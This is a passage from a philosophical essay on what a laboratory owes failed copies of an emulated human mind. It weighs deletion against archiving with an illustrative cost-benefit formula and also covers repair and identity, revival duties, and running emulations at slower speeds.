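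Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, treats a few minutes of pain and confusion followed by final death as roughly equivalent, for the patient, to never waking. If that is right, a copy that fails quickly loses little by the attempt. Merkle rejects experimental revival of frozen volunteers because the person who wakes might be somebody new who never consented. This objection applies less to the memory variant, which would remember the volunteer's agreement as its own, but a botched repair could change the variant enough for the objection to apply again.

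The engineer also has to decide what to do with the failed copies. Merkle discusses healthy volunteers who agree to let researchers build and run emulations of them. If an emulation failed within seconds or minutes, he would erase the data from that run, provided the volunteer had consented beforehand. If it failed over weeks or months, he would store it until someone could restore it. Whether erasing a two-minute copy kills anyone depends on the view of branching one takes. But if she stores every failed copy, and each later needs its own search for a repair, her rescues may fill the archive instead of emptying it:

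| Chance that each attempt works | Expected attempts per rescue | Expected failures per rescue | Net change in failed variants stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

A method has to work more than half the time before it reduces the number of failed variants. But one success would often show how to treat the rest, because the failed copies came from the same snapshot only minutes earlier. The engineer could undo each wrong repair and apply the right one. She would then have rescued five people who all remember the same partner and expect to go home to the same flat.

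In practice, she wouldn't know that the chance was 20 per cent, and her approach might never work. If she began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely, ten failures in a row should leave her about 10 per cent confident that the approach can work, and the eleventh attempt would have about a 2 per cent chance of success. Outside reviewers should set the maximum number of runs before the first one, because even after ten failures an engineer will usually have another idea to try.

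She could avoid making extra copies by running all her trials on one. She would run it for two minutes, halt it, replace the failed repair with another, and resume from where it stopped. If the fifth repair worked after four failures, this copy would have gone through all eight minutes of panic, but it would also be cured. In medicine, the same patient usually endures the treatments that fail and benefits from the one that works. The variant would remember more terror, and traces of the earlier repairs might make later ones less likely to work. Still, for a fault that appears within minutes, this seems fairer than leaving four copies uncured.

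Neither method suits the six-month variant. A failed repair might go unnoticed for five months, during which the copy would go on living and perhaps make another close friend. Four such trials could leave four more people in storage, so the engineer would need much better evidence from partial models before running this variant even once.

### Whether the same mind wakes

A repair could pass every test and produce a contented person, yet still fail the archived variant by replacing them with someone else.

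*Withering Minds* describes a fictional patient, Fenix, who is 65 and has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. He no longer recognises anyone, and his family feel that he is gone. Doctors regenerate his brain over three years, and at 68 he has the mental abilities of other people his age, but his memories, values and relationships were lost with the old tissue. An article from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity describes a happier hypothetical case, in which stem cells regrow Ronald Reagan's damaged brain tissue and his earlier personality returns intact. According to the article, most supporters of embryonic stem-cell research would agree that Reagan himself would survive this treatment. It is much harder to be confident that Fenix survives his.

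Reversing the memory variant's edit would be more like Reagan's case. The engineers know which connections they strengthened and by how much, so they can weaken those and leave the rest alone. The variant would keep its character, its childhood memories and any memories it had formed of the panic.

A repaired variant might still feel altered. Some patients say they have become "a different person" after deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* distinguishes between numerical identity, which is whether the patient who leaves hospital is the one who arrived, and narrative identity, which is roughly whether the patient's life and character still make sense to them as their own. The paper argues that the debate about these patients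 is mostly about narrative identity. The same goes for a variant that feels less sharp after a small repair, or oddly calm about something that used to frighten it. That could be a bad side effect, and the staff should take it seriously, but it is no reason to think the variant has died.

If the edit destroyed most of a variant's memory and character, the engineers could rebuild them by copying the missing parts from the base. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* suggests that many people would regard memories transferred from a computer into a brain as false, because the person never had the experiences. It cites Bernard Williams's story of Charles, who suddenly has what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. But Charles had no earlier connection with Fawkes, whereas the variant had the volunteer's memories until the edit destroyed them. Putting those back is more like restoring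 a damaged file from a backup. Memories the base has formed since the variant was copied would be false in the variant, so the engineers should use the base's old snapshot and not its current state.

Every part the staff take from the base replaces part of the variant. If they replace everything, they have deleted the variant and made another copy of the base, though they might well report this as a full recovery.

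Without a good record of the lost parts, the engineers would have to make up new ones, as in Fenix's case. McMahan holds that a person survives for as long as their brain can sustain consciousness, so on his account Fenix may have survived. His account gives much less support to the survival of an archived variant, which has no brain that lasts through the rebuilding, only a file that the engineers are rewriting. On Parfit's view, survival depends on psychological links. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* applies this test to a woman with severe dementia and finds that too few links remain for her to be the person who wrote her directive. A variant that wakes with an invented past would have even less in common with the archived variant than she has with her earlier self.

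According to an essay on regenerating the brains of dead patients, republished by the World Economic Forum (2016), the treatment does not restore anyone's health without psychological continuity and is "merely an unusual way of reproduction". Rebuilding most of a variant therefore replaces the variant rather than repairing it.

No sharp line separates a small repair from a complete rebuild. A slow rebuild might count as treatment where a sudden one would not. If the variant lived for some months between small changes, it would remember the previous stage at each new one. A person likewise changes a great deal between the ages of ten and sixty without dying. The engineers couldn't get the same result by making all the changes in storage and then waking the variant.

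The staff should also be wary of using how well the variant has turned out to judge whether it is still the same person. Everyone involved in a repair will want to believe that the pleasant person they now meet is the one they set out to help. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* considers whether we judge identity differently after an improvement than after a deterioration.

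This limits what a custodian can promise. Storing the memory variant preserves its chance of a future, because a modest repair might work. If only a rebuild could help a variant, the archive holds material for making a new person, and the custodian shouldn't tell the volunteer's family that the variant may one day come back. Anyone who wants a healthy copy of the volunteer can get one from the base with far less risk.

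### What people who preserve brains expect

All this assumes that an emulation can be the same person from one run to the next. There is some survey evidence on the separate question of whether an emulation can be the same person as somebody with a biological brain.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey, run between April and June 2025, of people who work on preserving bodies and brains. Of the 46 invited, 22 replied. When asked whether emulation, done as well as possible, would genuinely revive them, 13 mostly or fully expected that it would and three leaned towards yes, together 73 per cent of respondents. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned towards no, and one was unsure.

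With 22 respondents, one person changing their mind would shift a result by more than four percentage points. The researchers, several of whom work for or own organisations that preserve people, recruited through their own networks and a conference. They acknowledge that such respondents are likely to be optimists. The wording also makes the result harder to interpret, because respondents with no interest in preservation had to answer as they imagined someone they knew would. Other groups are less convinced. In one survey the report cites, about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In another, philosophers were asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a copy elsewhere, and 40 per cent called this death while 35 per cent called it survival.

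Running an emulation may not settle the matter. In *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, Cerullo (2016) predicts that most people will accept that preservation works once the first emulated human reports being the same person. But that report would be no better evidence than an emulation's claim to be conscious. One respondent to the 2025 survey, which Cerullo co-authored, pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic by definition. The same problem applies to a repaired variant's assurance that it is still itself.

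On average, the respondents also put the chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 at 62 per cent. This estimate doesn't apply to an archived variant. A preserved brain may have decayed before anyone reached it, the preservation may have damaged it further, and nobody yet knows how to turn a scan of it into a working mind. The variant doesn't face these obstacles, because it was already running when the operators saved it. It needs a repair for a bad edit, which the survey didn't cover. The 62 per cent also includes the possibility that emulation could revive only one person out of everybody in storage, so it isn't any particular patient's chance of revival.

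The answers about genuine revival don't apply here either, because they concern a move from a brain to a computer, and the variant has never had a brain. Someone could deny that the variant was ever the volunteer and still think that, when it wakes, it is the same variant that panicked.

### Whether anyone has to wake it

Once a safe repair exists, the variant is like a patient whose doctors have found a cure. Cerullo regards brain preservation as a life-saving medical procedure that people have a right to choose, and Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, argues for policies that promote cryonics from a general principle of beneficence. But beneficence alone seems a weak basis for a duty to revive, since a computer could generate complete descriptions of ten billion possible people and nobody would owe any of them a life. The variant has a claim that they lack because it has already lived,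 and because the laboratory damaged it and then stored it in order to help it. If the laboratory won't use the repair, it is choosing to make the pause endless. Reviving one copy meets the obligation, since the variant never had a claim to be several people.

Cost is a better reason to delay a revival than to refuse one. Running a variant would cost more than storing it, but Cerullo expects emulation to become cheaper, as gene sequencing did. The first human genome took 13 years and $3 billion, and by 2016 he thought the price might soon fall to a few hundred dollars. He adds that society can postpone revivals until it can afford them, and that if it never can, the preserved people are no worse off than if they had not chosen preservation. That may be a fair answer to customers who knew the risk, but the laboratory can't give it to a variant injured by the laboratory's own edit.

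Hospitals treat existing patients even though new people could be born instead. The same reasoning can answer a utilitarian who might object to reviving an archived variant because the same computers could support a new person, or another copy of a healthy one, with no risk of panic.

The variant can't consent before it wakes, and the volunteer's instructions may be a poor guide. Story argues that living in the distant future would be a transformative experience, meaning that it would change a person's preferences and they couldn't evaluate it beforehand. Somebody in 400 BCE, he says, could not have judged whether living in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be. This weakens a volunteer's request for revival just as much as a refusal based on dislike of the future. The best response is probably to treat the first waking as an offer that the variant can decline.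 After a week it would still know only a little about its new life, but it could ask for more time, go back into storage or ask for deletion.

An offer of revival is worthless if the variant can't stop running afterwards. Story imagines a company that runs an uploaded mind at 10,000 times normal speed and won't let it stop. Fifty years outside would be 500,000 years of tedium for the mind. Robert Ettinger, who founded the cryonics movement, had assured people that if they disliked the future they could kill themselves or "climb back into the freezer". Story replies that they might not be able to, and that even a well-meaning society might forbid suicide for generally good reasons. Thau considers suffering at the hands of the revivers the most serious objection to promoting cryonics. Returning to storage is technically much easier for a variant than for a frozen patient. Nobody should revive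 a variant without a guarantee, enforced by someone other than the revivers, that it can have itself halted whenever it asks.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) points out that people in the future may have no interest in reviving people they have no meaningful connection to. Their lack of interest wouldn't cancel a duty to revive the variant, but the possibility is a reason to give the job to a named custodian and set money aside for it. It is also a reason to revive the variant soon after the repair is ready, while more people who knew the volunteer are still alive. If the base is still running, it could be there when the variant wakes. Nobody else would remember the same childhood, although the variant may not enjoy meeting someone who has spent eleven years living the life it expected to have.

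## Deciding for a particular variant

On the day the operators halt the memory variant, nobody has a repair and nobody knows whether one will ever exist. They still have to do something with the file. If they work in the following order, they won't take the irreversible step before they know enough to justify it:

1. Stop the distress by halting the run.
2. Save the complete state and check the record.
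3. Look for valid instructions from the variant or the volunteer.
4. Estimate the prospects of repair and the risk of misuse, with help from someone the laboratory doesn't employ.
5. Choose an option.
6. Set a date for the next review and name the person who must hold it.
7. Record the reasons, including any figures.

The second step has some support in proposals for present-day AI. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively recommend that developers of the most advanced systems store the full state of every instance when it ends, so that somebody could later revive it and improve its existence. If that costs too much, they recommend keeping enough to reconstruct the state exactly or, failing that, as closely as possible. They suggest spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this.

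That percentage would give the least money to the variants that failed fastest. If a variant costs $10,000 an hour to run, the memory variant would earn $10 for its single hour, enough to store it as a difference file for about two months. A variant that ran for six months would earn about $44,000. Depositing a fixed amount for each failed variant is therefore better.

Valid instructions will settle many cases at the third step. The custodian needs the estimates when there are no instructions, or when the instructions depend on the estimates, as in "erase it sooner if you can no longer keep it safe".

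### Comparing archiving with deletion

A general version of the earlier calculation about refusing storage also includes the cost of keeping the variant:

**Value of archiving compared with deletion = *pV* − *qL* − *C***

Here *p* is the chance of a good revival, *V* is its value to the variant, *q* is the chance of misuse, *L* is the harm misuse would cause, and *C* is the cost of keeping the variant. Deletion counts as zero, so a positive result favours archiving.

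Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.05, *V* is 40, *L* is 400 and *C* is zero. Nobody has measured any of these. If the unit is a year of good life, a good revival gives the variant 40 good years. On the earlier scale, where a day of panic is as bad as twenty good days are good, a harm of 400 equals a thief running one copy in panic for twenty years.

| Chance of misuse, *q* (illustrative) | Expected benefit, *pV* | Expected harm, *qL* | Result |
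|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |

The harm from misuse is ten times as large as the benefit of a good revival, so archiving is better only if a good revival is more than ten times as likely as misuse. Here, that means the chance of misuse must be below 0.005.

The result is very sensitive to numbers that nobody can know accurately. It is +0.4 when *q* is 0.004 and −0.4 when *q* is 0.006, but no security expert could tell those two archives apart. Ten years without a theft would not help much either, since an archive with a 1% yearly risk would usually also go ten years without one. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that much of the expected damage from cyberattacks may come from rare events in which one shared flaw exposes many targets. A custodian with an excellent record could therefore still lose everything at once.

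A laboratory that wants to delete a variant can therefore justify doing so by slightly lowering its estimate of *p* and raising its estimate of *q*. To limit this, reviewers should estimate *p* as if the laboratory were doing the research it owes the variant. The formula still helps people find out what they disagree about. If two reviewers disagree only about the chance of theft, they should spend their time examining security.

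Setting the cost *C* to zero is reasonable for a variant that costs $55 a year, but not for one that costs $150,000, because that money could help other people. The custodian has to express that help in years of good life to include it in the formula. If *C* were 1, the limit on *q* would fall from 0.005 to 0.0025. Since other people bear this cost, a result that is negative only because of *C* would not make deletion merciful.

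### Keeping the choice open

The formula treats archiving as permanent, but a custodian who archives a variant today can still delete it in five years. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains why that matters with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government clears the forest now, it can't get it back. If it waits, it may learn whether the forest contains valuable genetic material before deciding whether to clear it. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

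In the case above, *q* is 0.01 and archiving scores −2. Suppose a five-year study will show whether engineers can repair this kind of fault. There is a 10 per cent chance that they can, in which case the chance of a good revival is 50 per cent. Otherwise it is zero, so the overall chance of a good revival is still 5 per cent. Suppose also that only a twentieth of the risk of misuse falls within those five years, so waiting has an expected harm of 0.0005 × 400 = 0.2.

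If the news is good, the custodian keeps the variant, and its prospects are worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.0095 × 400 = 16.2. If the news is bad, the custodian deletes it, which has a value of zero. The whole plan is worth 0.1 × 16.2 − 0.2, or about +1.4. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative, but they show that waiting can be the best choice even when permanent storage is worse than deletion.

All of this gain comes from the study. As the OECD points out, delay achieves nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning on condition that the thing has survived, and a repair discovered after deletion is no use to the variant. An archive offers much less than it seems to if its laboratory has ended all research on the fault and nobody else is working on it. The custodian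 should schedule the review for when the results are due, even if that date is inconvenient.

The gain shrinks when storage itself is risky. If half the risk of misuse fell within the first five years, perhaps because the archive was moving to new premises, waiting would incur a loss of 2 at the start. The plan would then be worth 0.1 × (20 − 2) − 2 = −0.2, so immediate deletion would be slightly better.

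The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay for the option of preventing it later. But he warns that every choice may carry a risk of irreversible harm. Deleting a variant is irreversible, but if a stolen copy spent a year in panic on a thief's computer, deleting it afterwards wouldn't undo what it had been through. Choosing the reversible option is therefore a good rule when the archive is secure, but not when it is under attack.

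There is some evidence that the option matters less than the basic estimates. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the effect was much smaller than that of ordinary questions about the forests' value. A custodian will probably gain more from a better estimate of *L* than from a more elaborate model of when to decide.

### Why some people would reject the formula

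The earlier objection from rights applies to this formula too, even if every figure in it is accurate. A score of −2 doesn't entitle the custodian to erase a competent variant that has asked to be kept. The objection can also count against archiving, since a score of +1.6 doesn't entitle the custodian to store a variant that validly refused storage.

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists possible rights for conscious emulations, including rights not to be experimented on and not to be shut down or have one's source code manipulated against one's will. These rights are plausible for an emulation that can say what it wants. They help less with a variant that has no settled will, because its silence is neither consent to a repair nor refusal of one. If engineers needed explicit consent for every change, the most damaged variants could never be treated.

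People who give priority to preventing suffering have a different objection, which is that the formula lets enough good years balance a year of torment. Bostrom and Shulman propose putting "great weight" on reducing suffering, especially severe suffering. One way to do that is to multiply the expected harm by a factor such as 10. The case where *q* is 0.001 then changes from +1.6 to 2 − 4 = −2, and the limit on *q* falls to 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

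A stricter version holds that no amount of happiness can justify any risk of extreme suffering. On that view the size of *q* hardly matters, because no archive is perfectly secure. But by the same reasoning, the laboratory should delete the healthy base, since a thief could steal and torment that too. The reasoning would also count against letting any ordinary person live another day. Most people who hold this kind of view will want to avoid these conclusions, and once they accept some risk for the base, they have to say how much they would accept for the variant. Bostrom and Shulman don't take the strict view, since the same document recommends preserving the states of AI systems.

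Another objection concerns the common scale. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction. People who call a loss irreversible may mean that it closes off options, or that it destroys something qualitatively distinctive, as the extinction of a species does. He says that a loss of the second kind isn't infinitely bad, but that people misdescribe it when they treat it as an amount of something else. Erasing the only record of a person seems to be such a loss, which is a reason to write down what the variant would lose, such as a friendship or an unfinished piece of work, next to the figure for *V*.

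### Three variants

The sequence leads to different results for the ten-minute variant, the six-month variant and a variant that can no longer think coherently.

#### Halted after ten minutes

The ten-minute variant panicked at once and never said what it wanted. If the volunteer directed the laboratory to erase any copy that fails within a day, an independent reviewer should confirm that the directive applies, and the custodian should then follow it. Someone who believes in a right to life can accept this because the variant remembers agreeing to it.

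Without a directive, people will disagree about what to do. Aaronson would presumably not object much to deletion, but the variant may still have a long future. The engineers know exactly what they changed and the variant has had little time to change further, so its chance of a good revival might be relatively high. If that chance (*p*) were 0.2, with the other illustrative figures unchanged, archiving would be better at any *q* below 0.02. Even with the factor of 10 for suffering, the limit would be 0.002, and a careful custodian might keep *q* below that.

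The laboratory should pause the variant while its engineers are studying the edit, and archive it if they find nothing. The case for deletion is stronger if the laboratory has stopped working on the edit and nobody else is interested in it.

#### Six months old and asked to stay

Suppose the six-month variant, with its cello and its close friend, told the staff before the halt that it wanted them to keep it. A variant in constant dread would be unlikely to ask to live. The staff should still check that it understood the risks of being kept, including theft.

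If it did, the custodian should keep it even if the formula gives −2. The harm in *qL* would fall on the variant, and people may take risks with their own future that nobody else may impose on them. For example, a patient can choose an operation that his surgeon would refuse if he were the patient. If *q* is high, the custodian should look for a safer archive.

The request might also mean that the variant wants to keep living with its dread while people look for a treatment. Many people with severe anxiety would make that choice. Suspension would then take away months with its friend that it values, and halting it "for its own good" would need the same sort of justification as treating a competent patient by force. The first step in the sequence is for a variant that wants the distress to stop or can't say what it wants.

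#### Incoherent, with no known repair

Suppose that another edit leaves a variant unable to finish a thought or recognise its own name. It cries out at intervals, and nobody can tell whether it is in distress. Sandberg worried about this kind of patient, one with no realistic chance of a cure. The operators should halt the variant, because they can't rule out that it is suffering.

If the volunteer left instructions that cover this state, the custodian should follow them after independent review. If she left none, the estimates matter more than in the other cases. With an illustrative *p* of 0.001 and a *V* of 40, the limit on *q* is 0.0001. If a repair would have to replace most of the variant's mind, much of the benefit would go to somebody else, so *V* would be lower. Cutting *V* to a tenth lowers the limit to 0.00001, and claiming that any archive is that safe would take great confidence.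 But few thieves would want a mind with no usable skills, and it may be less capable of prolonged terror than an intact one, so *q* and *L* could also be lower.

The custodian should keep the variant at least until the first review held late enough for new research to have changed the estimated chance of repair. If independent reviewers then find a real risk of misuse and no plausible way to repair the variant, deletion is defensible because it removes that risk and gives up only a very small chance of repair.

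| View | Ten minutes, no instructions | Six months, asked to stay | Incoherent, no known repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death is bad because of the future it takes away | Keep it if a repair is reasonably likely | Keep it | Deletion takes little unless somebody finds a repair |
| People have a right not to be killed | Keep it | Keep it | Disputed, since some would say it is no longer a person |
| Preventing severe suffering comes first | Delete it unless storage is very secure | Delete it unless storage is very secure, though its request may count | Delete it |
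| Aaronson's rule | Deletion is close to property damage | Keep it, because the base lacks its six months | Deletion probably destroys little of value |

The views agree most about the six-month variant, and all of them support stopping unwanted panic immediately. They agree less about saving the state, because someone who thinks no risk of torment is acceptable would prefer that the operators never make a lasting record. They disagree most about the ten-minute variant, though a sentence in the volunteer's directive could have prevented most of that disagreement.

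### Running a variant slowly

Some edits will leave a variant impaired but content, like the one that could no longer recognise faces. Pausing such a variant would not relieve any distress, so the laboratory should keep it running if it can afford to, as a hospital would go on caring for a disabled patient. If the laboratory can't afford to, it could run the variant more slowly.

Hanson expects emulations to retire to slower speeds once their minds have become too inflexible to compete for work. An emulation's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that runs at a thousandth of human speed needs about a thousandth of the computing power. Its simulated room can slow down with it, so the emulation need not notice any difference. But a half-hour visit from someone running at human speed would last less than two seconds for the variant.

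Running a variant slowly reduces the cost per calendar year, but not the cost per hour of the variant's experience. At a thousandth of human speed, the variant experiences under nine hours a year. Each of those hours costs as much to compute as it would at full speed, and the laboratory must also pay for storage over a much longer period. If computing prices are falling, the laboratory could give the variant more hours of experience for the same money by archiving it now and running it at normal speed later.

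Storage also sets a lower limit on the cost, because even a very slow emulation has to keep its whole state in memory. Grace and Hanson estimated the speed at which computing would cost about as much as memory, below which slowing down further saves little (Grace 2015, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*). Their middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, in a range spanning eight orders of magnitude. Grace writes that at such rates "immortality looks a lot like dying". At the middle speed, a thousand years outside would last about three seconds for the variant, and an emulation that had been running since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

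Running the variant slowly can't give it a recognisable life for about the price of storage. If the middle estimate is right, running it at a thousandth of human speed would cost ten million times as much as storing it. Even under the most favourable estimate, it would cost a thousand times as much.

A slow variant also depends on the outside world staying stable for longer. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that slow retirees are subjectively closer to death for this reason. If the laboratory fails after fifty years, a variant running at a thousandth of human speed will have experienced only about 18 days. Hanson compares such retirees to ghosts because they have little influence and faster emulations can usually ignore them. A custodian could easily neglect a variant that takes 50 minutes to say a sentence a human would say in three seconds. Gizmodo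 reports that Sandberg has raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live at the speed of the surrounding society.

A moderate reduction in speed seems more useful. At a tenth of human speed, the computing bill falls by 90 per cent, and the variant still experiences more than a month of life each year. Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed temporarily, so the staff could run it at normal speed when its friends visit. Running a variant slowly also gives the staff more time to notice hidden distress. If they check once a day, a variant at full speed could suffer for 24 hours before anyone noticed, but one at a thousandth of that speed could suffer for less than a minute and a half.

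That safeguard does not justify running a variant that the staff already know is distressed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the same computation produces the same experience at any speed, so running the memory variant slowly would spread its hour of panic over more days without making it milder.
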